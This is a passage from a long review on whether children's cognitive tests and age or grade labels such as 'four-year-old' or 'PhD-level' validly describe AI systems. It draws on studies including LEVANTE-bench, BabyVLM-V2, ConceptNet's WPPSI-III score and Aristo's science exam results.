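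Tong and colleagues see Moravec's paradox in these results. They compared how often the two annotators agreed on each task with how accurate the models were, and the two figures were close for most tasks. The exceptions were tasks on which people agreed more than 90% of the time but models averaged between 30% and 80%, and even less on perception. Most of these tasks were new in CogToM, which Tong and colleagues count as a strength because such tasks separate strong models from weak ones. Narayanan's point about the choice of tasks applies here, since a benchmark designed to find what models still get wrong will contain more inversions than a neutral sample would. The tasks with the lowest scores also depend on spatial layout, which vision-language models have trouble with even when no other person is involved.

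## Whether children's tests stay valid when given to models

Ullman's reply to Kosinski was about *validity*, which is how far the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. Validity depends on the conclusion, so a vocabulary test can be good evidence of which words a child knows but poor evidence of how well the child reasons. The evidence that children's tests are valid comes from testing children. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

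### What changes when a model takes the test

Psychologists usually test children's understanding of beliefs with picture books, but Tan and colleagues point out that researchers have given most of these tests to models in words alone. With a sentence such as "Anne moves the marble to the box", the model skips some of the work a child has to do, because the sentence identifies the event that matters and names everything in it.

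In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes in matrix puzzles with digits. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) includes one of these puzzles. The top row is 5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7, and the middle row is 8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2. The model has to complete the bottom row, which begins 1 2 2, 5 2 7. The middle digit stays the same along each row, the opening digits are always 5, 8 and 1 in some order, and the closing digits are always 3, 2 and 7 in some order, so the answer is 8 2 3. A solver has to find these rules but does not have to see that a shape has grown or turned. Models did badly on the matrix puzzles in LEVANTE-bench, which used pictures, so success with digits is not evidence of success with the children's version.

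The items may also be in the training data. A child usually hears the story of Sally and her marble for the first time during the test, whereas a language model may have read the story and its answer many times. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* lists such "approximate retrieval" among the reasons a high score may not show an ability. Hu and Frank concede that two of their test sets were public before any of their models' training cutoffs. GPT-3.5's errors on altered false-belief stories suggest that it was following the familiar version.

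A test given to a model loses some of what makes it hard for a young child, who has to pay attention, remember the instructions and hold back a tempting answer. The NIH (US National Institutes of Health) Baby Toolbox, released in February 2025, tests children aged 1 to 42 months. In its memory test, toddlers "feed" cartoon animals on a screen, wait six to eight minutes, and then have to pick out animals they have not fed before. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) adapted this test for vision-language models and left out the wait. The earlier pictures stay in the model's input, so it doesn't have to remember them over a delay, and GPT-5 scored 99.9% on this version.

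Other difficulties are new. Tan and colleagues asked the smallest models for a single letter because those models could not produce the structured answers requested from the others. They also resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels. Picture size alone changed Kimi K3's score on BabyVision by 19 points, so a choice that no child would notice can greatly affect a model's score.

### Difficulties that hide an ability

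Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Psychologists call requirements like this, which are unrelated to the ability being tested, *task demands*. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether task demands hold back weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hold back younger children more than older ones.

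Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which had extra training to follow instructions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and researchers can read these probabilities without asking the model anything. They used these probabilities to measure each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding | Did the difference shrink in larger models? |
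|---|---|---|---|
| Solving digit puzzles | Write the missing digits | Give the correct option a higher probability than the others | Yes |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one | No significant change |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give that word a high probability | Yes |
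| Telling a grammatical sentence from a faulty one | Answer a question about which is more grammatical | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability | Yes |

For the abilities with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* as a difference in log odds. If a model gets a share p of the answers right by the less demanding method and a share q by the more demanding one, then

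gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model scores 60% under a less demanding test method and 20% under a more demanding one, while a large model scores 80% and 60%. In log-odds, the gap is 0.41 + 1.39, or about 1.8, for the small model and 1.39 − 0.41, or about 1.0, for the large one. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its ability to solve digit puzzles and predict words showed up earlier under the less demanding method.

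Guessing might explain part of the gap on the digit puzzles. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option from a list, but it will hardly ever write three correct digits by luck. The grammar test avoids this problem because both methods involve a choice between two sentences, but its evidence is weaker. If size made no difference, a result that strong would still turn up about once in 22 tries, and two of the five model families scored close to chance when asked a question about grammar. On the questions with tempting wrong answers, larger models did not generally do better, because they strongly preferred the intuitive mistake.

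All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and today's leading models are much better at following instructions. But Tan and colleagues still had trouble with the answer format in 2026, which shows that the problem remains for small models. A small model may get a young child's score because it is weak in the ability being tested, because it struggles with the format, or both.

### The same score from different answers

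*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues take their definition from the statistician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer to a question, ξ is the ability behind it, g is a group, and F is the distribution of answers. In words, people with the same ability y should have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. When a question breaks this rule, psychologists call it *differential item functioning*.

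Children and models with the same total score on an arithmetic test may have got different questions right. Tan and colleagues found that children did relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at fractions.

| Question | Children who got it right | Models that got it right | Odds for children divided by odds for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a picture | 90% | 20% | 36 |
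| Addition | 70% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Multiplication | 30% | 65% | 0.23 |
| Fractions | 10% | 55% | 0.09 |

If the questions worked the same way in both groups, all the ratios in the last column would be close to 1. On a longer test of ten counting questions and ten additions like these, the same children would average 16 points and the models 8. On ten multiplications and ten fractions, the children would average 4 and the models 12. The mix of questions would therefore determine which group scored higher.

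The comparison assumes that children and models with equal total scores have equal ability, which is doubtful when most of the questions work differently for the two groups. Test developers therefore try to match groups on questions known to be fair to both, but nobody has established such a set for children and language models. It is also unclear how to sample models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public ranking listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. A hundred models may therefore differ from one another much less than a hundred children do.

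Researchers have given personality questionnaires to models, and the questionnaires have mostly failed validity checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Florian Dorner and colleagues, in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites two further studies that found arbitrary groupings. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a study of 56 models, found that a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

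A model can get a human-looking score on a questionnaire by giving the same answer to every statement. Many questionnaires include reversed statements, which are scored backwards. A model that always answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 gets 4 on ordinary statements and 2 on reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3, which is within the range of human averages that Sühr and colleagues cite (2.89 to 3.66). Children's ability tests have right answers, so agreeing with everything doesn't help, but a preference for the first option can still distort a score, so Tan and colleagues shuffled the options.

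### A test that psychologists dispute for infants

Some children's tests may not measure what psychologists thought they did, even in children. *Mental rotation* means imagining how an object would look after a turn. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed adults pairs of pictures of block figures. The time the adults needed to recognise the same figure grew in a straight line with the angle between the two views, as one would expect if they turned the figure in their minds.

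With infants, experimenters measure looking times, as Baillargeon did. To test mental rotation, they show an infant a block figure swinging back and forth through 240 degrees, then either the same figure or its mirror image turning through the remaining 120 degrees. If the infant looks at the mirror image for a different length of time, they infer that the infant rotated the figure mentally. Some studies have reported this result in three-month-olds.

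Aubret and Triesch (2025), in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, tested whether a neural network could get the same result without rotating anything. They trained it on about 219,000 videos that circle real objects, so that it learned to represent successive views of an object similarly. They then showed it views of block figures spanning half a turn. The network compared new views of each figure and of its mirror image with these earlier views, and it passed if the figure's closest match was better than the mirror image's.

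The network did well when the new views were within 20 degrees of the familiar ones, as they are in the usual infant experiments. A figure turned another five degrees looks nearly the same, so recognising it takes no mental rotation. Even comparing the pictures pixel by pixel gave a similar pattern. Beyond 20 degrees, the mirror image often matched the familiar views better than the original did. An earlier study had found that infants looked longer at the mirror image when the gap was small and at the original when it was 54 degrees. The researchers thought the infants' preference had switched from new things to familiar ones. Aubret and Triesch suggest that the original may instead have looked newer.

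Aubret and Triesch also simulated an experiment in which a toy turns on a turntable under a cover. Toddlers of 14 and 16 months looked longer when the toy reappeared facing the wrong way. A network that estimated the angle between two views, without working through the positions in between, also distinguished the right outcome from the wrong one. It failed on block figures turned by more than about ten degrees.

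Infants may still be capable of mental rotation. The network learned from more objects than a baby is likely to have seen, and it matched the infants only when it used the single closest view instead of averaging over all of them. But the age at which children acquire the ability is now uncertain, because looking times suggest three months, while response times and children's own explanations suggest four or five years. People who say that a model can't do what a three-month-old can may therefore be crediting infants with an ability they don't have.

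### What a fair comparison requires

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge behind an ability, from *performance*, the observable behaviour. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a machine may have a competence but fail to show it because of a superficial constraint, so researchers should test humans and machines under comparable constraints. *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) applied the methods of developmental psychology to language models. In a thread that year, Frank called many evaluations, perhaps most, "deeply flawed". He recommended treating chat models as "non-human subjects", because a researcher cannot make them repeat an answer exactly.

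Guidelines such as *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) have followed, and a few practices deal with most of the threats to validity:

- New items, which no model can have met in training.
- Control conditions, in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Block figures with large gaps between views would serve this purpose for mental rotation.
- The same items in the same format for children and models, as in LEVANTE-bench.
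- A comparison of errors as well as total scores.

Researchers should also give the test to people, rather than assume that people would get everything right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. People who took CoreCognition, for instance, missed some of the object permanence questions.

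Sühr and colleagues want a stricter standard, based on the psychologist Paul Meehl's demand that a test should put a theory in "grave danger", so that a false claim would probably fail. They conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits of AI systems and develop new tests for these systems. That would solve the problem of invariance by giving up the comparison with children, which is a loss for anyone who wants to know whether machines learn in the order that people do.

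### An infant test battery for models

BabyVLM-V2 shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Wang and colleagues turned all ten measures in the NIH Baby Toolbox that involve vision into tasks for models. They consulted two developmental psychologists and tried to change as little as possible, but still changed the measures considerably.

| Measure | What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
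| Picture vocabulary | Hears a word and touches one of four drawings | Reads the word and chooses one of four photographs |
| Looking while listening | Looks at the drawing that a voice describes | Chooses one of two photographs |
| Finding a named object | Points at it | Names the quarter of the picture that contains it |
| Delayed response | Remembers which of two walls a creature hid behind | Names the side of the picture through which an object disappeared |
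| Quick counting | Sees up to four dots for one second | Receives a picture between two blank ones |

Wang and colleagues also trained a small "baby model" from scratch on recordings from head cameras that three infants wore from about 6 to 32 months of age. They then gave it about 113,000 practice examples for eight of the ten tasks. On those eight, the baby model averaged 63.9%, compared with 87.6% for GPT-5, 93.0% for adults and 31.8% for guessing.

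The photographs come from the infants' recordings, so models are less likely to have been trained on them than on the drawings in a published test. But the baby model's practice examples show the same three children's surroundings as the test pictures, so the items are far from new to it. Its average score fell to 48.8% on videos recorded by adults. It scored close to chance on the two tasks without practice examples, although both resemble tasks that had them.

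The task on telling left from right lacks a control for pixel matching. The model has to choose the picture that matches a given one, and the wrong options are its mirror image. Because the correct option is an exact copy, comparing pixels would solve the task, just as it reproduced the infants' apparent mental rotation. The baby model scored 96.4% on this task. Wang and colleagues guarded against this problem in another task by placing the objects in different backgrounds, because matching identical pictures is trivial even for a small vision model.

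No child has taken the adapted tasks. Eleven adults did, which shows that the questions are solvable but not that they measure what the originals measure in a two-year-old. Wang and colleagues plan to test children online, which they expect to take a couple of years. So far they have mostly compared accuracy. They found that GPT-4o could hardly count beyond five objects, but without children's answers they could not say whether a child would make the same errors.

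The most direct evidence comes from the original drawings. The baby model got 13 of 24 questions right about which of two animals has more, where guessing would give 12. It got 2 of 6 right in counting and 3 of 12 in picture matching. There were few questions, and the model had trained on photographs rather than drawings, but these results don't support treating its scores on the adapted tasks as evidence that it has a toddler's abilities. Wang and colleagues replaced the original age-based scores with plain accuracy and do not assign the model an age. Their tasks are more useful for comparing models with one another.

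### Whether success is enough

Many people would object that a correct answer counts however the model reached it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) warn against denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from the human one. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take a pragmatic position in *Large Language Models*. The related thesis chapter *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* says the useful question is when people may reasonably credit a model with understanding, not whether that understanding is "real".

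Sühr and colleagues accept that a benchmark works well as a contest, in which any method that raises the score is allowed, and that rankings of models often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test with fresh items. The scores can still change a lot. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a related one.

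If only the task matters, the objection is right. It doesn't matter whether a calculator multiplies the way a schoolchild does. As with the false-belief tests, the method matters when someone uses the score to predict performance elsewhere. One program classified photographs of skin cancers successfully partly by relying on whether the picture included a ruler, so it would be of little use to a doctor whose photographs didn't include one. The pragmatic view has the same problem, because it credits a model with understanding on the grounds that doing so helps people predict the model's behaviour.

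GPT-3 did well on digit puzzles from Webb's team. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, the team also gave it a story that hinted at a way to move gumballs from one bowl to another. It mostly proposed "elaborate but mechanically nonsensical solutions" to the problem, which Webb said children can easily solve. Its success on the digit puzzles was therefore poor evidence that it could use an analogy to solve a practical problem. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models may well solve the gumball problem.

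## What an age or grade label says about an AI system

Researchers have compared computer programs with schoolchildren since the 1960s, when T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved picture analogies from an intelligence test. Depending on the version, it scored from just below the ninth-grade median to just above the twelfth-grade median. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, mention this result before reporting that their own, much larger system was average for a four-year-old. The lower label does not mean that AI had got worse, because Evans wrote his program for one kind of puzzle, whereas the makers of the later system had probably never considered the questions it faced.

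Calling an AI system a "four-year-old" can mean that it scored like a four-year-old on one test, that it has a four-year-old's ability in the area the test covers, or that it would perform like a four-year-old on other tasks. For most such labels, the evidence supports only the first claim, and sometimes not even that.

### ConceptNet and the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

ConceptNet 4 was a database of everyday knowledge that an MIT project had collected from web users. Each entry linked two concepts, as in "a fawn is a deer". Ohlsson and colleagues gave it the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence (WPPSI-III), a test for children from four to just over seven. A psychologist asks the questions aloud and the child answers in their own words, so the researchers wrote some 500 lines of code to turn each type of question into a database query. They added a routine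 for colours after the system answered "blue" to almost every question about them.

An IQ score depends on the age of the person taking the test. The database ConceptNet has no age, so Ohlsson and colleagues scored it as if it were a child of several different ages. Its verbal IQ was 100 as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. The label "four-year-old" means that its verbal score was average for that age.

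That age also depended on which parts of the test they counted. The examiner computes a verbal IQ from three of five subtests, including at least two from a core group (information, vocabulary and word reasoning). Each subtest score runs from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 for the child's age. The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up the examples in the table in the same style.

| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score as a four-year-old | Standard three | Best three | Worst three |
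|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 | 13 | 13 | |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 | 7 | | 7 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 | | 13 | |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 | | | 7 |
| Total | | | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| Percentile among four-year-olds | | | 50 | 79 | 21 |

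The percentiles convert into ages, at least roughly. Verbal IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 79th percentile lies 0.81 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ of about 112, and the 21st percentile gives about 88. On the standard three subtests, ConceptNet lost 12 points when its assumed age rose from four to five. If a year is worth 12 points on the other selections too, then

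age level ≈ 4 + (IQ − 100) / 12

This comes to about five years for the best three subtests and about three years for the worst three. The publisher's tables would give somewhat different ages, and psychologists don't use the full test for children as young as three. Still, an examiner who followed the rules could have called the system a three-, four- or five-year-old based on the same answers.

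The system's similarities score also depended on the scoring rule and the release of ConceptNet. The score rose from 13 to 19, the maximum, when the researchers accepted a correct answer anywhere among the system's top five. The system had also scored 19 on its top answers alone with an earlier release of ConceptNet, although the newer release had about 5% more concepts.

When scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet did better than about 84% of children in vocabulary and worse than about 84% in comprehension. Its mistakes were unlike a child's. Asked to name an animal that has a mane, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat, ConceptNet gave dog, farm, creature, home and cat as its five best guesses. Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that the result does not show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

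The researchers were less cautious in the title of an earlier report, *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. In 2013 their university, the University of Illinois at Chicago, published nearly the same story under two opposite headlines, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* and *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. In both versions, the computer scientist Robert Sloan says that scores this uneven in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong". A writer for the technology site Gizmodo dismissed the first headline as nonsense before reading the story, and thought that a machine truly as smart as a child was still 25 to 50 years away.

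### Eighth-grade science without the diagrams

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle spent several years building Aristo, a system for answering school science questions. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that it correctly answered 109 of 119 eighth-grade questions (91.6%). The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3%. Aristo also averaged 93.3% on three eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019 that the team had not used to build it.

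Clark and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. They left out diagrams because they were studying language and reasoning. Most of the questions that require a written answer also include a diagram. The questions they used made up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam.

New York's overall score weights the exam at about 60% and laboratory work at about 40%. A score of 65% meets the standards, and more than 85% meets them with distinction. Clark and colleagues make the "somewhat loose comparison" that Aristo would earn a distinction on its part of the exam, but add that science as a whole requires much more. If all questions carry equal marks, Aristo's part is a quarter of the exam, so a pupil who handed in only Aristo's answers would get 0.25 × 91.6%, or about 23%, on the exam and, with no laboratory work, about 14% overall.

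The exam also leaves out skills that its writers could assume a 13-year-old has. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that tests written for people don't directly test simple counting, the order of events or whether a situation is possible. Clark and colleagues tested Aristo's counting separately. In one story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets some milk, and the question is how many objects he is holding. Aristo scored 6% on such questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often chose "three". On another question, it found several sentences stating that the Moon orbits the Earth in about 27.3 days, then chose 365 days instead of 30.

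Aristo did better on some other skills it had not practised, such as answering questions containing "not", where it scored 94%. The grade label was therefore a fair description of its ability in text-only multiple-choice science, and it held up on new exams. But a teacher would assume that a pupil at eighth-grade level could count to three, and the label does not justify that assumption about Aristo.

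### From preschooler to PhD

The best-known series of labels is in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, assigned a stage of schooling to three of the company's language models. In the same month, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, labelled two of them in an interview quoted by Digital Trends.

| Model | Aschenbrenner's label | What he based it on | Murati's label |
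|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | Half-coherent stories, some picked as the best of ten tries | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary school pupil | Simple poems, stories, sums and code | "maybe toddler-level" |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-school student | Better scores than most high-school students on the SAT and other exams | "smart high-schooler" |

Only GPT-4's label rests on a test that people of the relevant age also take. For the older models, Aschenbrenner took what had impressed people at the time and judged at what age it would be impressive in a child. This method can give almost any age, depending on the ability chosen. GPT-2 could sometimes write a paragraph about the American Civil War, which would be exceptional for a preschooler, but as Aschenbrenner notes, it could barely count to five. He labeled the language models of 2019 preschoolers, but in the same year Aristo,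 which relied heavily on language models from that period, received an eighth-grade label.

Aschenbrenner calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but still finds them informative, and he uses them to measure progress. Models went from preschooler to high-school student in four years, he argues, so another jump of the same size could produce models as smart as people with PhDs by 2027. The forecast rests on his estimate that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to 2027. The labels make that number easier to picture, but only by treating school stages as equal steps on a scale, an assumption that failed even for Binet and Simon's tasks. The forecast may still come true, but Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the statement that GPT-4 is as smart as a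 bright high-school student the first "leap of faith" in the argument.

School labels also end with adolescence, when average test scores stop rising, so people now describe stronger models by qualifications that few adults have. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that Murati, in a talk at Dartmouth College, expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within a few years. The opening of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" without mentioning specific tasks.

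In 2024, claims that a model had reached "PhD level" were often based on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Aschenbrenner reports that people with PhDs in the relevant field got about 80% right, while the best model at the time got about 60%, using the majority answer from 32 tries at each question. People with PhDs in other sciences barely beat chance, even after half an hour or more with Google. So "PhD level" on the whole test is the level of a panel of specialists, each answering questions from their own field, and nobody with a single PhD reaches it.

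On other tests the label means much less. Aschenbrenner also mentions a computer science PhD student, not especially fond of mathematics, who scored about 40% on a set of high-school competition problems. By mid-2022 the best models scored 50%, so one could have called them PhD-level a year before GPT-4 came out.

### What can be said for labels

An age label is short and makes a comparison familiar to most people. It can also set a clear target. In 2008 Brooks listed the language ability of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old among the challenges for AI. Ohlsson and colleagues chose a children's test because they expected some parts of it to expose the weaknesses of AI systems. As far as they knew, no system in 2015 could reliably explain why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, though an average eight-year-old could.

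Tests made for children have practical advantages over tests that AI researchers write for themselves. Someone else chose the questions, and people already know how to interpret the scores. According to Ohlsson and colleagues, the American norm sample for the WPPSI-III included 1,700 children, far more than most AI researchers recruit for a human baseline.

Age or grade labels are most defensible when they cover a single school subject in a single format, as with Aristo. Even then they can mislead, since the models in LEVANTE-bench did relatively better at fractions than at addition.

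Children's mistakes provide the best argument for labels. Tan and colleagues found that the smallest models in LEVANTE-bench answered three of the six tasks much like less able children. A label that also predicts which wrong answers a model will give is more useful than one based only on a total score. *DevBench* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, supports this finding. It compared models with children and adults on seven language tasks, and models that did better on a task also gave more humanlike answers. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, came closer to adults' answers the longer it trained.

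If models pass through childlike stages as they train, an age would describe a stage of learning as well as a score. This is hard to check for newer models. Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of vision-language models whose developers publish versions saved during training. The pattern also did not hold on the other tasks, and part of it may come from how often small models make mistakes. For now, the evidence supports the claim that some small models answer some kinds of question like less able children, which is narrower than giving them an age.

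### Naming the test

The smallest improvement is to keep the comparison but state the test, the questions included and the people in the norm group. ConceptNet's result would then read "matched the average American four-year-old on three verbal subtests of the WPPSI-III, after researchers translated the questions into database queries". This wording does not imply that the system has a four-year-old's other skills, such as getting dressed.

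A description of an AI system's age or grade level should also give the wording of the prompt and the language of the test. When Tan and colleagues varied the instructions for one small model, its vocabulary scores ranged from 48% to 84%. Many of their models had lower vocabulary scores in German or Spanish than in English, and some also did worse in mathematics.

This kind of label depends entirely on human norms, and good ones are expensive. The publisher of the WPPSI-III keeps the questions secret and brings out a new edition only every ten to twenty years. Secrecy makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but prevents other researchers from checking what a model got right. The questions in LEVANTE-bench are public, so a model is more likely to have seen the answers.

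### A profile of abilities

A profile gives a separate score for each ability, as a school report does for each subject. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. They divide cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from correlations among people's test scores. They adapt tests made for people to measure an AI system in each domain.

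A profile would have shown that ConceptNet was strong in vocabulary and weak in comprehension. If AGI is defined by such a profile, a system has to match people across all of it, so vast knowledge can't make up for the weak long-term memory of 2025 systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this approach with naming its reference group precisely, but objects that it leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

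Hendrycks and colleagues also add the results up into an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, which brings back the weakness of a mental age. If the ten domains count equally, a system with full marks in five domains and none in the others gets the same 50% as one with half marks in all ten.

The list of abilities comes from research on people and may not suit machines. Language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not group into the usual human traits, and the same could happen with abilities. The score also depends on which abilities are tested. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory, including touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. The ten domains in the AGI definition are digital, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to pick up a crumb.

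### Rating the questions

Psychologists usually measure a question's difficulty by how many people fail it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* instead uses 18 scales to rate what each question demands. These scales help to predict a model's success on new questions. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to pick smaller test sets, GPT-4o assigns them from 0 to 5 using a detailed rubric for each ability. The abilities include attention, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and "mind modelling and social cognition".

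Such ratings could help interpret results on a test like CogToM's See-Know task, on which GPT-5.1 did poorly. Suppose the question about the two treasures rates 2 for mind modelling and 4 for attention, because many people come and go, while a question about someone who has not looked in a box rates 2 for mind modelling and 1 for attention. A model that answers only the box question correctly probably has trouble keeping track of the people, not with the idea that looking leads to knowing. A reader given only an age label would take the mistake as a sign of an immature theory of mind.

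This makes the method the most useful of the three for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar questions, which is what people usually want from an age label. But it takes more work, since every question needs a rating on every scale, and the ratings are only as good as the model that assigns them. It also loses the quality that made age labels popular, because a system at level 3 in attention and level 4 in logical reasoning is hard to picture.

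The method depends less on human norms than a profile does, because it can rate a question that no child or adult has tried. Its categories still come from the study of human minds. *Scales++* lists scales for knowledge, language, reasoning and attention, and one for spatial reasoning and navigation, but none for touch or grasping.
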